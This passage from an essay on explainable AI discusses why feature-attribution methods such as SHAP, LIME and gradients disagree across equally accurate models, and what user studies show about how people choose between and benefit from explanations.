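Gradient explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. A second loan scorer with the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 and the same threshold makes the same decision as the first for all eight applicants, but its gradient ranks feature 3 above feature 2. The abductive explanations are the same for both scorers because they depend only on the decisions.

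*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of trained model that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions still disagree. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compares traffic-scene models that perform about equally well. It measures the agreement between their feature rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The average was 0.32 for models based on pairs of objects and 0.07 for graph neural networks. A ranking from one accurate model is therefore weak evidence about which features matter in the world, even if it describes that model correctly.

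Explanation methods can also agree strongly. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP gave very similar overall rankings of the channels in medical recordings, with a few exceptions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that explanation methods agree more. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can both leave out what the user wants to know.

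### What people do with explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the network that predicted risk scores. When participants thought the two explanations disagreed, they could choose one or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%.

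The participants' reasons for their choices had little to do with the network. In 33% of cases they cited a method's theory or publication date, in 32% they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants could see the methods' names, so reputation may have influenced their choices. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model.

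This study measured people's preferences, not their understanding. A better test of understanding is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with other inputs. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed Anchors, found that its rules helped people predict a model's behaviour more accurately and with less effort than linear explanations did. Bassan and colleagues cite this experiment in favour of conditions over scores. They also cite one by Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig, which tested explanations of why a language model chose one word instead of another. These contrastive explanations still give each token a score, so the experiment doesn't show that subsets work better than weights.

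By contrast, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in 2020 that LIME's weights helped people predict a model's behaviour on tabular data. People's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask users what they like.

The evidence that people find Shapley values natural is also limited. Lundberg and Lee's study of how people divide credit had 30 participants for one small model and 52 for the other. Camburu argues that larger and better-documented studies are needed to show which kind of explanation is more useful. Participants in these experiments never saw formally verified subsets for a deep network, so the results don't show whether a proof of sufficiency makes an explanation more useful to readers.
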